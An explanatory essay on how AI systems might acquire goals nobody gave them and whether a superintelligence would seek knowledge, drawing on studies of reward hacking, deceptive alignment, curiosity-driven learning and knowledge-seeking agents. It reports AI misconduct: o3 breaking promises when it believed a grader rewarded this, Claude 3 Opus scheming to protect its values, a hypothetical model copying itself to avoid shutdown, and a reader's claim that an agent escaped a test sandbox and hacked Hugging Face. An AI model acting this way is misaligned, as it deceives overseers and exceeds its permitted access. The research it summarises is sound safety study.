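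One proposal for limiting the harm a system does relies on instrumental convergence. If most people's goals depend on a few widely useful things, a system that avoids interfering with those things will mostly stay out of everyone's way, whatever they want. This would work best where such things are plentiful. When two people need the last clean plate, the system needs some way to decide who gets it. People also care about things with few other uses, such as a particular woodland or a relative's grave, and a system that protected only money, energy and space could destroy these.

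A system without a final goal would also need some other standard for comparing its sub-goals. The chef can judge how many eggs to save because the restaurant's success determines what an egg is worth. Wentworth and Lorell don't yet have a standard to replace the final goal. They suggest starting with simple optimisation problems, dividing them into parts and writing down exactly which constraints each part inherits.

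A system may also pursue a sub-goal when doing so doesn't serve its main goal. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested in mazes sometimes picked up a key when there was no door to open. If training can teach a model to value keys in general, calling something a sub-goal doesn't guarantee that the model will pursue it only as a means to another goal.

Wentworth and Lorell also propose training a system to work on shared problems with many copies of itself, or with other systems, to see how it behaves. Good behaviour towards its partners would support the restaurant example. Testing the hope of general corrigibility would also require bystanders like the taxi driver, whose goals are unrelated to the shared problem and whose losses would not make it harder to solve.

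## How a system could come to have goals nobody gave it

The model that picked up useless keys in a maze behaved as if it had a goal nobody gave it, and writers on AI have proposed several ways this could happen. Training might lead a system to pursue a means as an end in itself, or produce a planner with its own objective. A model might copy goals from the people whose writing it learned from, designers might build a system that sets its own goals, or a system might arrive at new ones by reasoning. Critics answer that drives come from evolution, which no AI system has gone through.

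### Means that become ends

Soares's evolutionary example also describes a means becoming an end. Selection for leaving descendants gave people a direct desire for things like hot meals. In the If Anyone Builds It supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares add that such a desire is useful even if it is aimed slightly away from leaving descendants, since people who doggedly pursued food and friends left more descendants than people who lazed around. The desire works even in someone who doesn't know how food affects fertility. The mismatch shows only when a creature becomes clever enough to satisfy the desire without leaving descendants.

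The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways an AI system can end up with the wrong goal. In goal misspecification, people give the system a goal that imperfectly matches what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns the wrong general lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old location instead.

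*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how misspecification can turn a means into an end. Developers often use people's choices to estimate what they value. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, her AI assistant may conclude that she enjoys vegetables, when she dislikes them and eats them for her health. A common method of learning rewards can lead to this mistake because it assumes that people judge a situation only by what it offers now, when they also consider what it will lead to.

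Their mathematical example has three states, which could describe a medical research agent. Suppose the agent spends an average of 100 weeks looking for a promising drug, and each of these weeks is worth 0 to its institute. It then spends a week on a trial, which is worth −1, and a week delivering a cure, which is worth 100, before starting on another disease. This cycle is worth 99/102, or about 0.97, per week. Suppose also that the people rating the agent know that trials lead to cures, so they score each week of a trial 5 instead of −1. An agent that completes the cycle then scores (5 + 100)/102, or about 1.03, per week, while an agent that keeps one trial running for ever scores 5. Training for the highest score therefore favours an endless trial, which is worth −1 per week to the institute, the worst possible result.

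Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of means with ends has this effect if the final payoff is large and rare enough. The proof covers only their example and assumes the agent can stay at the means indefinitely. In practice, someone would probably notice a trial that never ended. The danger is greater when the means looks like progress for a long time, as collecting data might.

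Richard Ngo, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that there is a sharp line between means and ends. Plants hardly ever lose their genes for chlorophyll, because those genes evolved early and so many later genes depend on them that evolution can't easily replace them. A biologist could therefore describe a plant's other genes as means of passing on the chlorophyll genes, even though the chlorophyll genes aren't really ends. Ngo thinks that human values develop similarly. People start with a few goals, find strategies for achieving them, and then build further strategies on top. On this view, a final goal is just a goal or strategy that has become hard to remove because so many later ones depend on it.

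Other participants defended the usual distinction between means and ends. Someone who eats spinach only for health will stop if it turns out to be unhealthy, while someone who likes the taste may keep eating it. Many people work at a job for years without growing to love it. These examples show that the distinction helps predict behaviour, but they don't rule out some means becoming ends. One participant compared goals to a company's employees. Managers usually dismiss those who no longer help, but some become influential enough to stay and change what the company does.

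If goals become entrenched, the order of training should matter. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 small networks to find coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve learned a single goal, such as reaching a red cross, and the other 96 learned one goal and then trained on a second. The researchers tested each network in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs. They used the results from some pairs to give each object a score, much like a chess rating, and then used the scores to predict which object the network would reach more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, so the networks had fairly consistent preferences, even between objects they had never had to choose between in training.

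Features of the first goal kept some of their value after the second stage of training, even when the second goal didn't share them. If both goals were crosses, a network came to value crosses more strongly, but valued the second goal's colour less than it otherwise would have. Reversing the two stages could change the final preferences considerably. This fits Ngo's account well. However, Brown and Young rewarded both goals directly, and neither was a means to the other, so their experiment doesn't show that a means can become an end.

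### Inner optimisers

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues warned that training might produce an optimiser with an objective of its own, which they called a mesa-optimiser. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains why this could happen. A network that has to handle varied inputs may do better by searching for good answers than by memorising an answer to each one. This search may have a different objective from the training, because the two only have to agree on the training data. For example, if every dog in a set of photographs is white and no cat is, a network can identify the dogs correctly by their white fur, but it would then mistake a white cat for a dog.

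A model with its own objective might also understand that it is in training, and behave as its developers want so that they don't change that objective. Researchers call this deceptive alignment.

High reward doesn't reveal which objective a model has. Suppose the institute rewards an agent for research that passes review. The agent could do well because it wants the reward, or because it wants to lower a certain blood marker everywhere and expects the institute to give it more influence if its research looks good. It could also have no overall aim, only many habits that each suit one kind of task. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, which discusses a framework for predicting AI motivations from what training reinforces, stresses that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes later.

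There are far more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, which might make a system more likely to end up with one of those goals. But an agent that pursues a long-term goal has to work out why earning reward would help, which makes it slower than an agent that acts on habit. Developers also test models before release and can reject those with obvious faults, though this favours models that hide their faults as well as models that have none.

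*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to test whether models pursue reward. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automatic one, scores the model's work. If the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that aims to do that will behave the same as a model that aims for a high score. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore changed what models believed about the grader.

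Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. For the other, the researchers swapped the two preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. The grader and the leaders had to have different preferences because a model that learned only about the grader might infer that its developers wanted the same thing.

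Højmark and colleagues ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

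At the early stage, both sets of documents made the model more honest, perhaps because they drew its attention to promises. The difference between the copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone. The researchers also ran 14 coding tests about harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, while its preferences between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, changed comparatively little.

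This is strong evidence that training can give a model an aim its developers didn't choose, because a simple habit of breaking promises would not depend on what the model believed about the grader. However, the evidence comes from versions of o3 without safety training, and mostly from coding tasks. It also doesn't show whether reward was a final goal, since a model could seek a high score to protect some other objective. And it doesn't show that the model searches internally for high-scoring actions, as a mesa-optimiser would.

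Training a model to cheat seems to make it more inclined to seek reward in general. Højmark and colleagues tested a copy of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. Such a model's behaviour is hard to predict when no grader is present, because its aim then has no clear meaning.

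### Goals copied from people

A language model might acquire human-like goals before it receives any reward, because the text it learns from is full of people pursuing goals. Eric Drexler (2026) calls this the mimicry channel in *The Resource Frame*. To predict what people will write, a model has to represent how they think, and some of them want to stay alive, gain power or carry out long-term plans. It can then reproduce this thinking when the context calls for it. For example, a model continuing a story about a computer that is about to be switched off might have the computer secretly copy itself. If the same model were running as an agent and was about to be switched off, it might do the same.

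Drexler argues that copied patterns depend on context and are easier to change than drives around which a whole system is organised. Some behaviour of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus fits this view. It has schemed to protect values about animal welfare in some situations involving animals, and values about avoiding harm in some others, but it rarely schemes in general. However, the model may hold both sets of values all the time and act only on those that seem relevant. Its values may also come as much from Anthropic's training as from imitation.

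Reinforcement learning could make copied goals less dependent on context. If persistence or secrecy copied from human writing helps an agent earn reward, reinforcement learning will strengthen it, and the agent may then show it in situations unlike those in the original text.

### Systems designed to set their own goals

Researchers call a system that chooses its own goals autotelic. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) builds one by extending ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning in words and taking actions. A ReAct agent normally gets its task from a user. The extended version can also generate its own tasks, so it works roughly like this:

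1. The agent looks at its environment and at any broad purpose its designers have given it.
2. It writes a task for itself in ordinary language.
3. It reasons about what to do, takes an action and reads the result, and repeats this until it considers the task finished.
4. It leaves any lasting results in the environment, such as a file, and goes back to choose another task.

Such an agent at the institute might decide to list all the unexplained results in the laboratory's records and then repeat the strangest experiment. Earlier methods for encouraging curiosity usually reward individual actions, whereas this agent produces whole goals that people can read.

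Nobody at the institute chose these tasks, but they may still be instrumental goals rather than final ones. Designers can make an autotelic agent prefer some kinds of task to others. If they tell it to choose tasks that will help patients, and it drops any task that turns out not to help them, its tasks are only instrumental goals.

Today's systems still have limited ability to choose goals. Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026) surveyed research in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* and concluded that prompts, preset objectives and reward functions still drive most systems' behaviour. Methods for generating goals tend to work only in particular domains, and they lack the internal drives that open-ended exploration would require. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared language models with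 people on a task where participants choose their own goals. The models differed from one another, but none fully matched the richness or range of human exploration.

These are limits of present methods that better models may overcome. Akinrele and colleagues also describe goal drift, in which an agent gradually moves away from its assigned objective over a long series of interactions. An agent could therefore end up pursuing a goal nobody chose, even if its designers never meant it to set its own goals.

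### Reasoning about final goals

In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen argues that a superintelligence might have to work out its final goal for itself. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, whether a paperclip can be 20 nanometres long, and whether something is still a paperclip when no paper or people are left. Programmers can't settle every question like this in advance, so the system has to learn the answers.

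Petersen argues that a system could learn a final goal, despite a problem he calls Hume's dilemma. A system can learn an instrumental goal by checking whether it serves some further goal. But if it checks its final goal against a further standard, that standard appears to be its real final goal. If it changes its final goal without any standard, the change is arbitrary and it has learned nothing. Petersen answers that the system can aim for coherence, adjusting its goals and beliefs until they fit together, without treating any as beyond question. For example, the institute's agent might ask whether a pill that patients must take for life counts as a cure. It could compare the possible answers with what it knows about the disease and why people want to be cured.

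Petersen then tries to show that such reasoning leads to ethics. Software can easily copy itself, so a superintelligence would see little difference between its own future self and another system that carried on its work. If its goals have to fit with those of its successors, Petersen argues, they should also fit with those of its predecessors, including its human designers. A paperclip maker would then realise that people want paperclips they can use. Because its designers' goals are connected with those of other people, the system would end up looking for the most coherent way to combine everyone's goals. Petersen thinks this plausibly amounts to ethical reasoning.

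He estimates the chance that superintelligences will automatically be highly ethical at only about 30%, because the argument needs several plausible claims all to be true. The argument also may not apply to goals simple enough to specify exactly, such as maximising the number of objects of a certain shape, size and alloy.

The weakest step in the argument is from a system's successors to its designers. People often know what their parents wanted for them and choose something else, and this doesn't make them incoherent. Training can also give a network complicated preferences that nobody wrote down and the network never reasoned about, as Brown and Young's mazes show on a small scale. A system that later reflected on its goals would start from those preferences, and might make them more coherent without making them more ethical. Reflection could still change its goals in ways that are hard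 to foresee. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* says its framework leaves out the effects of reflection and deliberation, although these may be very important.

### The argument that drives come from evolution

Critics think these scenarios rest on confusing intelligence with traits of evolved animals. Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, argues that being smart is different from wanting something, and that human reasoning comes with desires to dominate rivals and amass resources because humans evolved by competing with one another. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, quotes a similar argument by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who holds that AI systems did not need to evolve a survival instinct, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

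Pinker accepts that machines can have purposes. He explains purpose as control guided by the difference between the current state and a goal state, which applies to a thermostat as well as a person. His essay describes AI systems as incapable of abstract or step-by-step reasoning, which is no longer true. Neither point affects his claim that intelligence alone doesn't give a system a goal, but that claim leaves open which goals training might give it.

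Drexler argues that training selects for different things than evolution does. Evolution favoured abilities that helped animals survive and reproduce. Developers select a network's parameters, design and training data for how well the resulting system performs tasks, and the system's own survival isn't part of the objective. Many copies of a model can also share what each learns, so knowledge can last without any individual copy having to. Drexler therefore expects AI systems by default to apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or a role, without having goals of their own, such as wanting to play a game they were trained to win.

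In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that the word "goal" has two meanings. It can refer to an evolved creature's lasting drives, which are tied to its own survival, or to a program's narrow targets, which depend on the context. In his view, genes have interests because what an organism does affects how common its genes become. A moth whose wing pattern fools predators benefits from the deception without understanding it. A deployed language model has no such stake in deceiving people, so Boudry thinks its deception is only apparent, like the romance of a chatbot that declares its love.

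He also says that AI systems will sit idle until somebody asks them for something. A reader objected that an agent running OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the reader's account is accurate, the incident shows how far an agent may go once it is working on a task, but not that it would have acted without one.

Boudry's argument is a good reason not to expect a machine to be jealous or power-hungry merely because it is intelligent. It is less reassuring about harm, because a system can pursue a harmful outcome without having anything to gain from it. Boudry says that a virus can do plenty of damage without wanting to kill anyone. The late version of o3 broke its promises when it believed the grader would reward this, whether or not it had anything to gain in Boudry's sense.

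### Selection on deployed systems

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection already acts on AI systems because they vary, new versions inherit features from old ones, and competition determines which survive. He expects competition between companies and between militaries to favour systems that are deceptive and seek power.

Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich accept that AI systems meet these conditions, but argue that only blind selection tends to produce selfishness. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, yet most are friendly because breeders choose the friendly ones. People likewise choose which AI systems to develop and release, and most customers want systems that are safe and cooperative. Competition doesn't have to make products dangerous. Airlines, for example, compete fiercely, but flying has become much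 safer because passengers care about safety.

This is a strong reply when buyers can recognise the trait they want. Passengers learn about plane crashes, but people may not be able to tell an honest model from one that is honest only when it expects a reward. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested it under those conditions might select it for its honesty. Boudry agrees that developers may have to judge AI systems by their outward behaviour, as dog breeders did for thousands of years.

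Dogs sometimes bite despite selective breeding, and Boudry attributes the biting to their descent from wolves. AI systems have no wild ancestors, but they learn from the writing of humans, who evolved, and Drexler acknowledges that language models reflect the biological ancestry of their training data.

Some selection might also happen outside human control. If many copies of an agent share a store of notes, a note that leads agents to keep and repeat it could spread even if it doesn't help them do their work. This is speculative, but Boudry agrees that superintelligent systems competing freely to survive and reproduce might come to seek dominance and resist being switched off. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

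Drexler concedes more in a footnote, where he accepts that goal-directed and even self-preserving behaviour can arise through reinforcement learning, imitation of people, or designs that maintain goals over time. He calls this "contingent agency" because it depends on how people build a system, not on intelligence itself. But these conditions are already common. Developers train language models on human writing, use reinforcement learning heavily, and build agents that keep working towards a goal for hours.

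Drexler also argues that anyone who says every sufficiently capable AI will become dangerous has to prove a universal claim, which a single safe way of building such an AI would refute. He is right about the logic, but a safe design helps only if developers use it. More usefully, he argues that developers can change contingent goals by changing how they build and train systems. To do this reliably, they would need to know whether further training had removed an unwanted goal. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour might teach a reward-seeking model only what graders reward in particular situations.

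## Whether a superintelligence would seek knowledge or complexity

A superintelligence would need to learn about the world to achieve almost any difficult goal, but it might not care about knowledge for its own sake. The institute's agent has a reason to study the proteins involved in the disease it is trying to cure. If it also spent years mapping the moons of Neptune, even though this could not help any patient, it would seem to value knowledge as an end. People who expect a superintelligence to be curious often argue that because it would study what helps it achieve its goals, it would also study things that don't.

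### The value of information

Decision theorists define the value of information as the expected value of the best choice after learning a fact, minus the value of the best choice now. Suppose an agent can use only one of two drugs. The safe drug will cure 50 patients. The risky drug has a 40% chance of curing 100 patients and otherwise cures nobody, so it cures 40 on average. Without more information, the agent should choose the safe drug.

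Now suppose the agent can first find out whether the risky drug works. There is a 40% chance that it does, in which case the agent will use it and cure 100 patients. Otherwise the agent will use the safe drug and cure 50. Before it learns the answer, it can expect

0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70

cures, so the fact is worth 20 cures. The agent should run a trial that delays treatment and loses 15 cures, but not one that loses 25. Once it knows the answer, finding it out again is worth nothing.

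A fact is also worth nothing if it can't improve the choice. A test that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the drug works, would be worth 10 cures here. If it were right 60% of the time, it would be worth nothing, because even a favourable result would raise the risky drug's chance of working only to 50%, no better than the safe one. An agent that enjoyed learning might run the 60% test anyway.

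The value of information therefore depends on the agent's goal. An agent with a bounded goal has little reason to learn more once it is almost certain of success. An agent with an open-ended goal might do research for millions of years because each discovery helps it achieve a little more. It could look just like an agent that values knowledge for its own sake, except that only the latter would seek facts that were useless for the goal.

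### Why calculation could replace curiosity

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the If Anyone Builds It supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would probably investigate the world without having anything like human curiosity. In people, curiosity combines an impulse to investigate, pleasure in finding the answer, and a belief that knowledge is worth having for itself. It probably evolved because facts often turn out to be useful in ways nobody could foresee. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind without this drive could still decide what to investigate by estimating how useful the information would be, so it is a false dilemma to say that a mind must either be curious or never learn anything new.

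One objection is that nobody can calculate the benefit of a complete surprise, such as finding buried treasure after digging up an odd patch of soil just to see what is there. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even human curiosity follows patterns. People are very curious about a strange squawking from the bathroom, slightly curious about discoloured soil, and not at all curious about why their hand is still attached to their wrist in the morning. A mind without curiosity could study past discoveries, learn which kinds of oddity tend to be worth investigating, and set aside some time for them. It might do this better than people, whose curiosity evolved long before science. For example, students are often bored by the mathematics of lightning, although it is far more useful than stories about Thor.

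A mind that already seeks information when it is useful has no reason to add a drive for curiosity. Yudkowsky and Soares compare curiosity to a drug that makes people feel delighted whenever they open a car door. People open car doors to get somewhere, and the drug wouldn't help them do that. It might even leave them opening and closing the door all day. Telling the system how pleasant curiosity feels wouldn't help either. A system that wanted only to make titanium cubes could correctly predict that it would enjoy being curious, but it would still refuse to change because it would then make fewer cubes.

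Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument about boredom and the love of novelty. An agent without either could avoid getting stuck repeating itself by calculating when to try something new. Suppose it can pull any of a large number of levers, and each lever gives a fixed reward that is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1. A simple strategy is to try a certain number of levers and then keep pulling the best one. The agent does best on average by trying 13 levers if it has 100 pulls, and about 140 if it has 10,000. With more pulls, it should try more levers but spend a smaller share of its pulls trying them.

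Their example is a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and controls a billion galaxies. It can't work out the best recipe in advance, so it might spend a million years using up one galaxy to try every plausible kind, never repeating one exactly. Once it expected almost no improvement from further experiments, it would turn all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that for ever. It would know that a person would find this unbearably dull, but it would not be making a mistake, because variety is not part of its goal.

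This is a convincing argument that intelligence doesn't require a drive for curiosity or novelty, but it is weaker as a prediction about the systems people will build. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language models may end up with some instrumental strategies mixed into their final goals, and that a system rewarded early in training for exploring might develop its own instincts about what to investigate. They add that a system with a basic curiosity drive might later replace it with a more efficient calculation. That would make sense only if the system regarded its curiosity as a tool. If it valued discovery for its own sake, the titanium cube argument would work in the opposite direction, and the system would keep the drive because it would expect to make fewer of the discoveries it cares about without it.

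### Whether a system can learn without curiosity

Calculating the value of information exactly is often impractical. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) proves that no efficient method can do it in general, even for "naive Bayes" models, in which one hidden cause, such as a disease, affects many symptoms that are otherwise independent. With 30 yes-or-no tests, there are more than a billion possible combinations of results. Efficient methods exist for some simpler problems, such as those where the hidden causes form a chain, and good approximations exist for others. A superintelligence would therefore have to rely partly on rules of thumb, but it could follow a rule that favors gathering information without valuing information for its own sake.

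A more serious problem arises at the start of training, when a system knows too little to make even a rough estimate. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put an agent in a virtual maze of nine rooms and rewarded it only when it reached a goal in the room furthest from the start. It never reached the goal in any trial, so it had no reward to learn from. They then added a curiosity reward. A network predicted what would follow each of the agent's actions, and the agent received a larger reward when the prediction was less accurate. Familiar rooms became predictable and stopped producing this reward, so the agent moved on. With both rewards, agents usually learned to reach the goal every time.

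Burda and colleagues also trained agents on curiosity alone, with surprise as the only reward, in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. Although the agents received no reward for points, they outscored an agent making random moves in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how they processed images. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to destroy bricks, a half-destroyed wall is harder to predict than a complete one, so the agent kept hitting bricks. Staying alive also became an instrumental goal, because losing the last life brought back the full wall, which the agent had seen many times.

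Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity worked so well partly because game designers place new things where they want players to go. Laboratories aren't designed to lead curious people to a cure in this way. Even in some games, such as Ice Hockey, exploring had little to do with scoring, and the curious agent could do worse than one that moved at random.

Some AI researchers conclude from results like these that developers will have to build curiosity into any system that learns to act in a complicated world. This is plausible for a single agent that starts from nothing, but agents in a large group could each act on a different guess about how the world works and share what they learn. The group could then learn from their successes and failures even if no agent was curious. Language models also begin with an enormous record of what people have already explored. And once a system understands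 its situation, it can seek information to achieve another goal, as a person reads a boring textbook to pass an exam.

Developers might therefore be able to remove a curiosity reward late in training without making the system less capable, but the system might keep the habits it had learned from the reward. If means can become ends during training, curiosity is a likely candidate because it is useful in so many tasks.

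### Agents that stare at noise

The well-known flaw in rewarding surprise is that random events stay surprising forever. Burda and colleagues tested this by putting a television in their maze and giving the agents an action that switched it to a random channel. The agents learned to reach the goal much more slowly, though some eventually reached it consistently.

The problem goes back to the first designs for artificial curiosity. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) describes two that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. The first rewards an agent for the size of its prediction error. The second rewards it for how much that error falls after its network learns from what it has just seen, so pure noise should earn almost no reward. But a single observation gives only a rough idea of whether the network is improving.

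Bhaskara and Wang's own design adds a second network, a critic, which estimates how large the agent's prediction error at each place will be after training. The agent's reward is its current error minus this estimate. For example, if the error is 5 and the critic estimates that it will fall to 1, the reward is 4. If the error is 7 and the estimate is also 7, the reward is 0. The critic can learn quickly because it only has to estimate how hard something is to predict, not what will happen next.

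They tested the designs on a grid of 900 cells. Half the cells always showed the same picture of 200 black or white pixels, and the other half showed a new random picture at every visit. The table gives the average error on the learnable half after 35,000 steps.

| What the agent was rewarded for | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error (Schmidhuber's first design) | 7.11 |
| Fall in error after one update (Schmidhuber's second design) | 2.94 |
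| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Error above the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Error above the true level of noise | 1.74 |

A network that guessed halfway between black and white for every pixel would have an error of about 7.07. The agent rewarded for prediction error therefore did no better than if it had learned nothing about the learnable half, because it spent nearly all its time looking at noise. Random movement was unusually effective here because nothing in the grid blocked the way to the learnable cells. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested their design in more complicated environments, but *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) also found that rewarding learning progress helped agents explore a three-dimensional maze despite random distractions.

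An agent that explores in order to reach a goal may be less prone to this distraction. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared an agent that learned to reach a goal with one that also received a bonus for novelty. The agent with the bonus spent roughly two to four times as long in a room with a noisy television, even after it had found the goal. It also visited 91% of the possible states, compared with 36% for the other agent, but many of the extra states differed only in what was on the television. The noise reduced the two agents' success rates by similar amounts, 11% and 8%, so they differed mainly in how much time they wasted.

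These experiments show that designers can make an agent seek novelty or learning for its own sake. They also show that small changes to the reward produce very different behaviour, so calling an agent "curious" doesn't reveal much about what it will do.

### Knowledge-seeking agents

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, a 2011 paper by the AI researcher Laurent Orseau, describes how an ideal agent would act if knowledge were its only goal. The agent needs no teacher or outside reward, because its whole purpose is to explore its world as well as possible. It considers every world that a computer program could describe and chooses actions that help rule some of them out. No real computer could run such an agent exactly, but its definition is precise enough to prove theorems about it.

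In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with MIRI, Orseau explained why knowledge might be a better goal than reward. Some agents that maximise reward would take control of their own sensors and feed themselves high scores. An agent that seeks knowledge can't gain any this way, because it already knows what it would feed its sensors. It also never has to choose between exploring and pursuing its goal, since exploring is the goal.

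The 2011 agent worked only in worlds without randomness. Orseau said that in any other world it might treat noise as information and stare at a detuned television for ever. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) corrected this by changing what counts as knowledge. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), the 2011 agent maximises entropy, or how unpredictable its observations are, while the 2013 agent maximises how much it expects its observations to change its beliefs about which world it is in.

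Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have heads on both sides. The first toss has an entropy of 0.81 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss, but it is expected to provide only 0.31 bits of information about which kind of coin it is. If tails comes up, the agent knows that the coin is fair and has nothing more to learn from it. The entropy-seeking agent still earns a full bit from every further toss, so it could go on tossing forever. The information-seeking agent can't expect to earn more than one bit in total from the coin, so it looks for something else to study.

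Orseau and colleagues also proved that the later agent avoids traps it could never escape, since it would learn little there. For the same reason, an agent of this kind would want to survive and would probably want better instruments and more computing power. If there is always more to discover, its goal is open-ended, and it has as much reason to gather resources as an agent that wants to make as many paperclips as possible.

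An agent that insists on finding out what every action does may eventually try one that destroys it or something people need. To avoid such traps, the agent needs some idea of where they are. In an online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, one participant described a basic trade-off between learning and staying safe, and recommended having a person or another trusted agent do the exploring.

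Orseau's agents are good evidence that a highly intelligent system can seek knowledge purely for its own sake, as we would expect from the orthogonality thesis, but they provide no evidence that a system built for another purpose would develop that goal.

### Complexity and open-endedness

A system might instead aim to make the world more complex. This differs from seeking knowledge, since an astronomer can learn about the stars without changing them, and a system could fill a planet with intricate machinery without studying it. The goal is also hard to define. One common measure of an object's complexity is the length of its shortest complete description. A thousand digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very short description, while a thousand random digits usually have to be listed one by one. A system that maximized complexity by this measure would therefore favor random noise,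 such as television static, over a rainforest.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define a related property that excludes static. They call a system open-ended if it keeps producing things that are both novel and learnable to an observer. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting the system's product number T after seeing the first t products. The two conditions are:

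- Novelty: for any t and any later product T, there is an even later product T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: if the observer has seen more products, t′ instead of t, the error on any later product T is smaller, so ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

Ordinary static fails the novelty test because an observer soon learns that every pixel is random, and later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. A television that keeps switching to an unrelated kind of static fails the learnability test because watching the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next. Whether something is open-ended also depends on the observer. A series of new aircraft designs might be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse could learn nothing from it and a far more advanced alien would find nothing new in it.

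Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2024 that any superhuman intelligence must be open-ended, because surpassing people across a wide range of tasks requires making discoveries, not just reproducing what people have recorded. They doubted that training on a fixed collection of human data would be enough, and proposed systems that form hypotheses, test them and learn from the results.

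The argument is persuasive about what a system must be able to do, since nobody can cure a disease that has no treatment by repeating what is in the textbooks. But open-endedness is a property of what a system produces, as judged by an observer, so a system can be open-ended without having novelty as a goal. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a Go program that trained by playing against itself. It kept finding strategies that surprised experts, who could then learn from them, although its training rewarded it only for winning.

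A superintelligence also probably wouldn't have to keep producing novelty forever. It could discover a cure that no human would have found and then stop. If its later discoveries became too difficult for people to understand, it would no longer be open-ended for human observers, even though it would be more intelligent than before.

An open-ended system may be harder to control than one with an ordinary goal. Hughes and colleagues point out that such systems often have no well-defined objective that people could change, and become less predictable by design. In a broad field such as mathematics, one might spend its time proving obscure theorems that nobody needs. The researchers say nobody has yet solved the problem of steering an open-ended system towards useful results without making it less open-ended.

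### Intelligence as a final goal

Venkatesh Rao's *Intelligence Reconsidered* (Contraptions, 2017) rejects a sharp distinction between being intelligent and valuing intelligence. It defines intelligence as the ability to think interesting thoughts, and contrasts minds that think only to achieve something with minds that enjoy thinking. The first kind stops thinking as soon as it can, like the sea creature in a Daniel Dennett story that uses its brain to find a rock to settle on and then eats the brain. A mediocre mind that enjoys thinking may therefore think more than a brilliant one that doesn't.

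This may well be true of people, who get tired and bored, but it is less true of a machine with an open-ended goal, which would always have another reason to think. Rao also accepts that a mind without curiosity might solve very complex problems. His essay is therefore better read as a description of the AI systems he would like people to build than as an argument that a superintelligence must be one of them.

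*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) makes a bolder argument, drawing on the philosopher Nick Land. It accepts that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence doesn't make a system kind. But it argues that a system which keeps improving itself, in competition with others, would not keep pursuing a goal as trivial as paperclips. Such a system would have to preserve the idea of a paperclip while its understanding of physics changed completely, and keep translating that idea into its new picture of what the world is made of. A rival that simply valued intelligence would be spared this effort. The paper concludes that, over time, competition would favour systems that pursue greater intelligence for its own sake.

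The essay argues that human drives which evolved for local purposes have become much broader. An urge to explore the next valley has led people to map the cosmic microwave background, and a wish for status has helped to produce rockets and abstract mathematics. The essay predicts from this history that an AI system's goals will expand in a similar way as it becomes more intelligent.

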